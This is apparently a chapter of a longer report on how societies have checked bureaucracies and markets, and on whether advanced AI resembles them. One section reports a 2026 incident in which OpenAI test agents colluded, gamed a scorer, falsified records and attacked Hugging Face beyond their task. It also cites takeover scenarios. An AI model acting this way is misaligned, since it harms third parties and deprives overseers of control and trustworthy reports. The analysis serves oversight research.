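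The East India Company depended on Indian soldiers, and many of them rebelled in 1857. British troops and other Indian soldiers defeated the rebellion, but it still brought the Company to an end. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858, so Indians remained under British rule.

### Rivals and laws

Allied armies ended the deportations from the Netherlands by defeating Germany. This is strong evidence that rival states can check a government when its own subjects cannot, though the rescue came too late for most Dutch Jews. Rival states can also offer people somewhere to go, as Sweden did for the Danes in 1943. Similarly, Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Their departure deprived East Germany of workers and encouraged people who had stayed to demand reform.

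A farmer who can sell to several buyers is harder to underpay than Chicago's wheat farmers were. But competition can also make a system treat people worse, as the Staffordshire potters complained it did with child labour. States at war have taxed and conscripted their subjects more heavily, even when they later gave them something in return. In India, the Company fought France and its Indian allies for decades, and the threat gave Company officials an argument for raising more taxes and troops.

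Law's separate contribution is harder to measure, because laws need someone to enforce them. Dutch law did not protect Jews once the occupiers issued the orders and Dutch officials carried them out. In *Boekhouders van de Holocaust*, a book about those officials, Bakker argues that failures by people and agencies inside the country effectively placed Jews outside the protection of the law. The habit of following official instructions, which makes a government predictable in normal times, also helped the registration run smoothly.

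Parliament had more success with the East India Company because the Company depended on it for loans, the renewal of its charter and the protection of the Royal Navy. Parliament also had a motive to intervene, since many MPs distrusted the fortunes that Company men had brought home and feared the money would buy political influence. The Acts turned this leverage into a permanent right to inspect the Company's letters and overrule its decisions.

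Poor information weakened these controls too. The 1784 Act restricted the governor-general's power to start wars without approval from London, but allowed exceptions when an enemy was attacking or preparing to attack. Because it took about a year to get an answer from London, the governor-general usually had to judge for himself whether an exception applied. Richard Wellesley, who held the post from 1798, fought Mysore and the Marathas and greatly enlarged the Company's territory. The directors grew alarmed at the debts he had run up, and he was replaced in 1805, but Britain kept most of the land he had conquered.

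## How did societies bring bureaucracies and markets under rules?

Parliament could read the East India Company's letters, but the governor-general still knew far more about what was happening in India. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. In the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. "Moral hazard" is bad behaviour once the agent has the job, such as slacking when nobody is looking. "Adverse selection" comes earlier, when a job attracts the wrong people, such as ideologues who join an agency to pursue their own cause. Most of the rules societies have made for officials and firms deal with moral hazard, by making bad behaviour easier to discover and increasing the penalties for it.

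### How much checking is enough?

The standard answer comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Suppose an official gains *g* by cheating, inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. The average penalty for cheating is then *pF*, and cheating stops being worthwhile when *pF* reaches *g*. If the official gains 10 and the penalty is 50, inspectors have to catch cheats at least one time in five. If the penalty is 500, one time in fifty is enough.

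Severe penalties may not make up for having few inspectors, because a court cannot take more from an official than he has. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence.

Inspectors also punish some honest officials by mistake. If they do so with probability *q*, an honest official expects to lose *qF*, and cheating is unprofitable only when (*p* − *q*)*F* exceeds *g*. Inspectors who catch 30% of cheats but also punish 15% of honest officials will not deter the official in the example, because 0.15 × 50 is only 7.5. Frequent investigation can also do harm. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that officials under outside monitoring worry too much about being investigated.

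The economist Benjamin Olken tested audits in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In some villages, Olken arranged for officials to be told in advance that their project would be audited. Engineers later sampled the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Knowing that an audit was coming reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, but a good deal still disappeared. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives.

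### Reasons, records and judges

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes it easier to check federal agencies, which write most of the detailed rules under American law. The section reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, name the law that authorises it, and let interested people send in data and arguments. The agency must issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, then usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone with an interest can also petition the agency to issue a new rule or repeal an old one.

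Another section, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011), requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and to order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. According to a guide from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors, and they look only at the reasons it gave when it acted, not at better ones its lawyers think of later. They do not decide what they would have done in the agency's place.

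In 1981, for example, the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that most manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1983 because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The judges could see this gap in the argument without being engineers, which partly answers Weber's complaint that amateurs cannot supervise experts.

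The Act's rule-making section exempts military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and contracts, and an agency with "good cause" can skip the procedure. Danzig says that people experience the less regulated parts of government, such as those that issue security clearances, as black holes.

A court also depends on the record and on somebody to bring the case. Auditors can check the accounts or inspect a road themselves, but their findings are of little use if the auditors answer to the people they inspect, as China's provincial statisticians did in 1959. Elections also let voters dismiss whoever is in charge, but each voter has only one vote to judge thousands of decisions, most of which they have never heard of.

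### Patrols and alarms

Congress cannot read everything that agencies write. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways it can supervise them. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to go to court, then wait for someone to complain. The paper argues that critics who had long accused Congress of neglecting supervision were looking for the first kind when they should have been looking for the second.

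Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Interest groups do most of the work of watching the agency, so legislators can spend their time on problems that voters care about and will thank them for solving. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that an agency might be under firm control even when Congress hardly seemed to be watching it.

The conclusion depends on whether the complaints are honest. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that a legislator who does not investigate must rely on officials, who may prefer to say nothing, or on outsiders, who may mislead her for their own benefit. She can still learn something if she understands their motives. She learns little when a chemical company complains that a pollution rule is too strict, because it would probably say so about any rule, but she should take the same complaint seriously if it comes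 from an environmental group. Lupia and McCubbins think Congress often creates the conditions for this kind of learning, so that legislators can delegate to experts without giving up control.

Complaints also come only from people who know that something has gone wrong. Olken tried a kind of fire alarm in Indonesia by inviting villagers to meetings about the road projects and giving them anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect. It reduced the theft of wages, which cost the villagers money directly, but not the theft of building materials.

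Regulators also have to act on the warnings they receive. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of financial markets, about the fund manager Bernard Madoff in 2000. The SEC looked into Madoff more than once and missed the fraud, which continued until he confessed in December 2008. A law passed in 2010 gives people a share of the money when their tips lead to large penalties. That should produce more warnings, but the SEC missed Madoff's fraud because its investigators mishandled warnings they already had.

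### Procedure as control

Congress may hear a complaint too late to do anything about it. McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast) explains why in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999). Suppose the House of Representatives wants a pollution limit of 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they compromise on 50. The agency then announces a limit of 60. The president prefers 60 to 50, so he will veto any bill to restore the original deal, and Congress will rarely have the two-thirds majorities it needs to override him. A later president could also push the agency towards 60 by appointing a new head.

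The three scholars argued in 1987 that procedure helps prevent this. An agency that has to publish its plans cannot surprise Congress with a finished decision. It also has to build a record that will survive in court, which takes more work when the decision is far from the law's purpose. Rules about who can take part can "stack the deck" in favour of the groups the law was supposed to help.

McNollgast apply the same reasoning to the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress had passed a bill to restrain agencies in 1940, but President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed it to protect the New Deal, his programme of economic regulation. After his death in 1945, Democrats expected to lose the presidency to a Republican. They also trusted the courts more, after 13 years in which Democratic presidents had chosen the judges. They therefore accepted procedures that would make New Deal policies hard to reverse.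 If this is right, the Act was partly a way for one party to limit what its successors could do, though McNollgast accept that fairness mattered too. The usual account is that the Act tidied up what courts already required and passed without controversy.

The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The theory predicts the opposite, though Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly organised for it.

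Agencies also use procedure for their own ends. Magazinnik cites the political scientist Rachel Potter, who points out that an agency moves first and can choose rules that lock in what it wants. For example, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 runs to more than 2,400 pages but does not say whether insurers must provide free contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services settled that question with a rule.

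### The double movement

Governments have controlled markets by making rules for the people who trade in them, because nobody appoints a market and there is no agent to dismiss when it does harm. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi describes a "double movement" behind these rules. The trading classes sought self-regulating markets through free trade and laissez-faire, while others sought to protect people and nature through measures such as factory laws. Polanyi noted that business also needed protection from the market, which fits the case of the potters who asked Parliament to limit child labour.

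Polanyi describes a tendency for societies to react against unregulated markets, but he did not think the reaction would always come in time or take a good form. He regarded fascism as one response to the breakdown of the market system.

Financial history gives some support to a narrower version of the idea. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation*, Banner (1997) reviews 300 years of evidence and attributes new regulation to crashes. The three best-known American examples fit this pattern.

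| Collapse | Law | Lag | What the law added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, October 1929 | Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 4 years 7 months | The SEC, and regular reports from listed companies |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months | A regulator for auditors, and personal certification of accounts by chief executives |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | Stricter rules for big banks, a consumer finance agency, and supervision of derivatives |

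After the 1929 crash, Congress passed no major securities law until Roosevelt took office. The Securities Act of May 1933 made companies publish their finances before selling new shares, and Congress created the SEC a year later. Both came after the worst of shareholders' losses, as the Dow Jones index of leading shares had fallen almost 90% by the summer of 1932.

The energy company Enron hid its debts in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a great deal to lose by objecting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other work that auditors could do for the companies they audited. It passed quickly in part because a second company, WorldCom, admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, while the Senate was still considering its bill.

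Congress passed Dodd-Frank in response to the mortgage crisis, in which credit ratings had failed badly. Regulators then had to write hundreds of detailed rules. One of them, which the SEC adopted only in October 2022, makes companies recover bonuses that executives earned on false accounts.

These lags are measured from each collapse, but the harm began earlier. Enron had been hiding debts for years before it failed, and lenders had been making bad mortgages for years before Lehman collapsed.

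Crises explain only some of these rules. Romano (2024) examined 25 major US banking laws passed since the creation of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in 1913. She classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of the end of one. The other 15 came in calmer years. The crisis periods cover only about a fifth of the years, so Congress passed major banking laws roughly two and a half times as often in them as at other times.

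A law passed in a hurry may also address the wrong cause. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the legal scholar Paul Mahoney argues that neither the story behind the 1930s securities laws nor the one behind Dodd-Frank matches the data.

Governments often loosen the rules again once business recovers. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023.

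### Regulators who serve the regulated

Even a rule that looks strict may exist to help the industry it regulates. Stigler claims in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase.

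In Stigler's explanation, companies have more reason than the public to pay attention to the rules that affect them. Limits on oil imports cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 each, too little to give most people a reason to study oil policy, but the oil companies had billions at stake. Stigler calculated that they would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. They preferred the limits because cash would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share.

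He thought the most valuable favour a government can do an industry is to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Federal control of deposit insurance had cut the number of new banks by 60%. Thousands of firms applied each year to become interstate truckers, but the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they carried grew.

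His most striking evidence is the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railways mainly carried freight over long distances, since trucks threatened that business little. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, which is what a government concerned only with road damage would have chosen.

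Stigler showed that capture happens, but he did not show that it is the rule. An essay in ProMarket, an online magazine from his university, says that his most famous sentence overclaims. Later events also count against him. Congress freed the airlines from most of these controls in 1978 and the truckers in 1980, although established trucking firms and their drivers' union fought to keep the protection. If the industries had controlled their regulators, they should have been able to prevent this.

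### Evasion and delay

Firms also adapt to rules they do not control. A study published by the ECGI, a European network for research on corporate governance, compared the dates of corporate scandals and new regulations in 26 countries over 200 years. According to a summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, regulation tends to follow scandals, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduces later misconduct. More regulation predicts more fraud, and one reason they give is that firms move their activities to areas the rules do not cover. The rules may still have reduced fraud, because new rules create new offences and bring in more inspectors to find them, which can increase the amount of fraud detected.

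American limits on deposit interest are a clear case of a rule being evaded. In 1933 Congress banned interest on current accounts and let regulators cap the interest on savings. When market rates rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money into money-market funds, which worked much like bank accounts but had neither the cap nor deposit insurance. The day after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, one of these funds announced that it could not repay its investors in full. Other investors began to withdraw their money, and the government had to guarantee the funds to stop the panic.

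Procedural requirements also have drawbacks. *Improving the Environment for Agency Rulemaking* (1993), from ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reports that many programmes were years or even decades behind schedule. It says that people saw rule making as so "creaky and accident-prone" that administrators would try almost anything else. The Administrative Procedure Act makes it easy for them to avoid rule making, because its notice requirement does not cover general statements of policy. Requiring agencies to give reasons can therefore lead them to make policy in ways that give the public less chance to object.

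Regulatory delay also raises prices for consumers. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative burden of federal reviews. Large firms can bear such costs more easily than small ones. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the cost of complying with Dodd-Frank has driven many smaller banks out of business. Big banks may gain from this even if they opposed the law.

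### When correction comes after the damage

Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, since catching the last few offenders can cost more than the harm they do. Tolerating some offences makes sense when each does limited damage, as with tax evasion or padded road budgets, but not when a single failure could do enormous damage.

Suppose a chemical plant earns its owner $10 million a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, ten times the profit, so the plant should close. But if everything the owner has is worth $500 million, a court cannot take more than that. His expected loss from an accident is then only $500,000 a year, so he will keep the plant open. A larger penalty would not change his decision, because he could not pay it.

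To learn from a disaster, a society also needs enough people and institutions to survive it and make the correction. After Lehman failed, the US government could still borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to rescue other banks, and Congress could still pass a law. Danzig notes that the controls on bureaucracies and markets developed over centuries, and he expects AI to leave less time to react. Even over centuries, correction came too late for the millions of people who died in the famines in Bengal and China.

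The harm also has to be noticeable. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and some scientists warned at once that it would poison people. But lead damaged children's brains gradually, without a sudden event like a stock market crash, and parents could not easily trace the damage to petrol. The US government began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and did not finish until 1996.

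When a single accident could be intolerable, governments usually check safety in advance. An American company needs a licence before it can run a nuclear reactor, and inspectors can shut the reactor down before anyone gets hurt. This avoids waiting for a disaster, but it adds to the burden of procedure, and the inspectors have to judge the risk of an accident that may never have happened before.

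## How far does advanced AI resemble a bureaucracy or a market?

Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so people try to judge how dangerous one would be by looking at similar things that already exist. Corporations are a popular choice because they pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and have been around for centuries. Some writers find their record reassuring. Others think AI differs from corporations in the ways that matter most, or that current AI doesn't pursue goals at all.

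### The argument from corporations

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) breaks the usual case for worrying about AI into three steps. First, developers will probably build superhuman systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Second, those goals will probably be bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify everything people value or how to make a system adopt those values. Third, the systems will be capable enough to take control, either suddenly with some overwhelming technology or gradually by gathering money and influence.

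Grace then rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Competition favours corporations that pursue goals. A goal such as maximising revenue may work well for a while and later do blatant harm. A large corporation can also do far more than any individual. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because it implies that corporations are on course to destroy humanity, while most people think they cause ordinary problems that other organisations can keep under control.

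The obvious replies are that corporations are made up of people who can restrain them, aren't clever enough, or don't act coherently enough. Grace accepts that one of these may be right, but then anyone arguing for AI risk has to name the condition that corporations fail to meet and show that AI systems will meet it. She still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

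Critics have replied that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and governments have a worse record. Some have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Others have seized enormous power over their own people and caused disasters. Corporations may have behaved better partly because governments would never let them have nuclear weapons or become rivals.

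The East India Company, a corporation that taxed and fought like a government, supports this reply. Parliament brought it under control because Parliament was stronger and the Company needed its money. Today's corporations also operate under stronger governments, so their record is reassuring about AI only if something stronger than AI will restrain it.

Even so, no government has destroyed humanity or ruled all of it, so part of Grace's argument holds. How much of it holds depends on what one infers from the fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened yet. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war for about eighty years. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.5% each year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore quite compatible with an annual risk that would probably lead to one within a few centuries.

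### What a corporation cannot do

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the kind of differences Grace asks for. Some concern the tasks on which a group can outperform its best member.

A group does best when it can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can each work on a part. The board game Go can't be divided up like this. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world champion at Go in 2010, it could have picked the best player on its staff, but advice from colleagues would hardly have improved that player's moves, and the champion would have won. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go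 than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee.

A corporation eventually beat the best Go players by building a program to play the game. In 2016 AlphaGo, developed by the Google subsidiary DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's staff could share out the engineering work in a way they could never have shared out the playing of a game.

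Dividing up work also saves only a limited amount of time. Suppose a project takes one engineer 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. Ninety engineers can finish the other 90 weeks' work in a week, so the project takes 11 weeks. A million engineers would still need at least 10. A single system that thought fifty times as fast as a person could finish the whole project in two weeks, because it would also get through the dependent steps faster. This assumes that the time is spent thinking. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the 10 weeks if they were spent waiting for patients to respond to a drug.

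A corporation has to hire more people to do more thinking, and they then spend much of their time explaining things to one another. An AI system could run more copies of itself, or use one large model for a problem too big for any human mind. It might also improve the way it reasons. Arbital says that corporations rarely try to improve their reasoning, and gives the example of internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Very few companies use them, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers.

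The people inside a corporation also limit what it will do. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their employees would balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. Managers bear some of the risks personally. If a company profited from murdering a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would get much of the gain, while the managers who arranged it might go to prison.

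Finally, a corporation has to deal with governments, customers and other corporations that think as fast as it does. Arbital argues that an AI system might not have to, because its speed would magnify a small lead. If one project were two months ahead of the next and its system thought fifty times as fast as a person, the system could do more than eight years of human thinking before the other caught up.

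Arbital's point about staff is strongest when a plan would kill the staff too. Dutch registry officials helped the Germans find Jews and objected only when the Germans wanted to use the same records to conscript Dutch workers. Human staff make it very unlikely that an organisation will set out to kill everyone, but they give less protection to people they don't care about.

Grace has another reason to doubt that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person could take over. Human power comes mostly from shared, accumulated knowledge and the ability to work together. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day fetching a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI system would also need people to give it jobs, pay or legal rights before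 it could use much of society's power. This is a good argument about a single system, but as Grace acknowledges, it doesn't rule out rapid progress by many systems that together are more capable than a large number of people.

Arbital argues that people who say superintelligence will be no more dangerous than corporations ignore the differences between the two. It also argues that calling corporations "the real danger" changes the subject, unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. But Arbital's list of differences describes a hypothetical machine, and only some of them apply to present AI. Developers can already run thousands of copies of a model. An agent doesn't normally rewrite the model it runs on, although people can use it to help build the next one.

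### Are large models agents?

Grace and Arbital both discuss AI systems that pursue goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans argue that the large models behind chatbots are not systems of this kind. An intelligent agent, they say, perceives a changing world, updates its picture of it as evidence comes in, and thinks of new goals, whereas a large model estimates which words are likely to follow one another in an enormous body of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, and of the people whose ratings helped train the model.

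They think people mistake these models for agents because it is hard to think clearly about anything so large, and a story about a character is easier. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell call it a "category error" to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

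In March 2025, the four authors accepted that somebody might one day build an artificial agent, but thought existing attempts were still very far from human abilities. They also rejected the idea that making models larger would turn them into agents.

Their description fits a model that has only learned to predict text. But developers often train a model further by rewarding it for completing tasks, and then connect it to tools. The resulting system takes an action, receives the outcome and tries something else. Its knowledge may still come entirely from human writing, but so does much of what a lawyer knows. Whether such a system has goals of its own is debatable, but anyone trying to control it needs to know whether it will keep working towards a result in ways its instructions forbid.

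### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

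Much of the trouble came from impossible tasks. The designers of the test estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs had no weakness that agents could exploit in the required way. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, much as Soviet managers who had missed their targets reported goods that did not exist. Within hours the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But after reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI was not using that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead they spent days trying to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked.

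The agents organised themselves rather like a bureaucracy. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Agents developed conventions for claiming a piece of work or vetoing a plan, but they also duplicated work and came into conflict. As in Weber's offices, the work was specialised, there were files, and a project could continue after the agent that started it had stopped.

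The agents cooperated more readily than human officials usually do. Some recruited others to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing the test. Cotra says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free-ride and were often eager to help even when they gained nothing. Companies use bonuses and supervision to get this kind of effort from their staff. Here the cooperation made things worse for OpenAI, because the agents worked well together on something OpenAI had not authorised.

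Few agents refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out two exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to trick people into helping, although it had already played a leading part in the attack. Arbital predicts this kind of refusal from a corporation's employees. The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, so their figures cannot show how many others might have refused.

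Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They tampered with records to fool the automatic scorer. He adds that an internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype it did not intend to release. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the models customers use.

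But other companies have had similar problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

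The investigation left a lot unknown. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, limited it to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. But many of them had stopped at the same moment the day before, for reasons the investigators don't know, so nobody can say how much further they would have got. The investigators were also not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

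Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is her personal judgement, and there is no scale to check it against. She imagines a hidden group of agents inside an AI company that recruits newer models and gradually gains control of the company's work. She says the July agents were not trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term. Redwood Research's *AI swarms* argues that agents with short-term aims could still make a later takeover easier, for example by damaging security systems that would have stopped future models.

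The incident is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems only retrieve information, because the agents recruited other agents, which a library catalogue cannot do. Farrell and his co-authors could fairly reply that the aim came from OpenAI's test, and that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations. If so, the agents resembled an organisation chasing a badly designed target more than a machine with secret plans, though the attack on Hugging Face was the same either way.

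### A coherent plan or a hot mess?

Bostrom's scenario requires a machine that sticks to one aim for a long time. According to the "hot mess" theory, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, so a very capable AI might fail by doing something senseless. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by asking models the same questions many times and separating consistent mistakes from inconsistent ones. They used a standard formula:

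Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose three officials repeatedly value a house that is worth £200,000. The table gives their errors in units of thousands of pounds, squared.

| Official | Valuations | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
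|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Always £220,000 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Ben | £180,000 or £220,000, equally often | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Cass | £210,000 or £230,000, equally often | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Ann behaves as if she were aiming at the wrong value. Ben misses by just as much each time, but he isn't aiming at any particular wrong value.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Long attempts were also less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

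Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally consistent or less so, though that result was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

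In an earlier survey that the paper includes, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This fits Arbital's view that corporations rarely pursue any single goal consistently, but the survey measured people's impressions rather than what organisations do.

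These results make Bostrom's scenario somewhat less likely, but they are easy to overinterpret. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as consistent and inconsistent errors both fall. For example, if total error falls from 100 to 10 while that share rises from 40% to 80%, inconsistent error falls from 40 to 8 and consistent error from 60 to 2. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones can work on much longer tasks. Finally, the tests had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

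The July agents were in roughly that situation, since they prioritized passing the test over following the rules for passing it. Each agent could make mistakes or stop early, but the others kept working on the same problem for days. A bureaucracy can be consistent in the same way even when its staff are not, because one official can find a file that another forgot.

Averaging answers from several copies of a model can make the result more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 16 answers removes about 94% of the variance. This reduces random mistakes but leaves the ones that all the copies share, which are comparable to the exaggeration in China's harvest reports. In practice an agent often can't average its attempts, because it may be unable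 to undo an action and try again.

Present AI most closely resembles a bureaucracy when many agents divide up a task. It hardly resembles a market in how it chooses what to do. It differs from both because developers can easily copy it and record much of its work, and because each step depends little on a person. The investigators could read what the July agents wrote as they decided to join the attack, which no auditor can do with a human official. But about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries that the agents had created. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI systems to analyse it, and these systems sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably.

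| | Bureaucracy | Market | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Official purposes, mixed with the interests of its staff | None of its own, though traders have theirs | Targets from training and instructions, which agents may pursue in forbidden ways |
| **Speed** | As fast as its staff can think and consult one another | Prices can change in seconds, but production takes longer | Can reason and write faster than people, but must still wait for experiments and deliveries |
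| **Copying** | Must recruit and train each new official | People can copy the rules, but not the local knowledge of traders | Developers can start thousands of copies, all with the same faults |
| **Dependence on people** | Needs staff, who can refuse orders but often don't | Needs buyers and sellers, who may have little choice | Needs people to supply computers, power and access, but not to carry out each step |
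| **Openness to inspection** | Keeps files, but officials can hide or falsify them | Prices are often public, but the reasons for them are not | Developers can record actions and written reasoning, but the records may be false or too long to read |

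## Would missing or false data limit an advanced AI?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked quickly and in large numbers, but they wasted days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not using. Danzig calls intelligence "impotent without information" and expects even a superintelligence to need facts about weapons, targets and people. He concludes that people who fear powerful machines should worry as much about data as about the machines.

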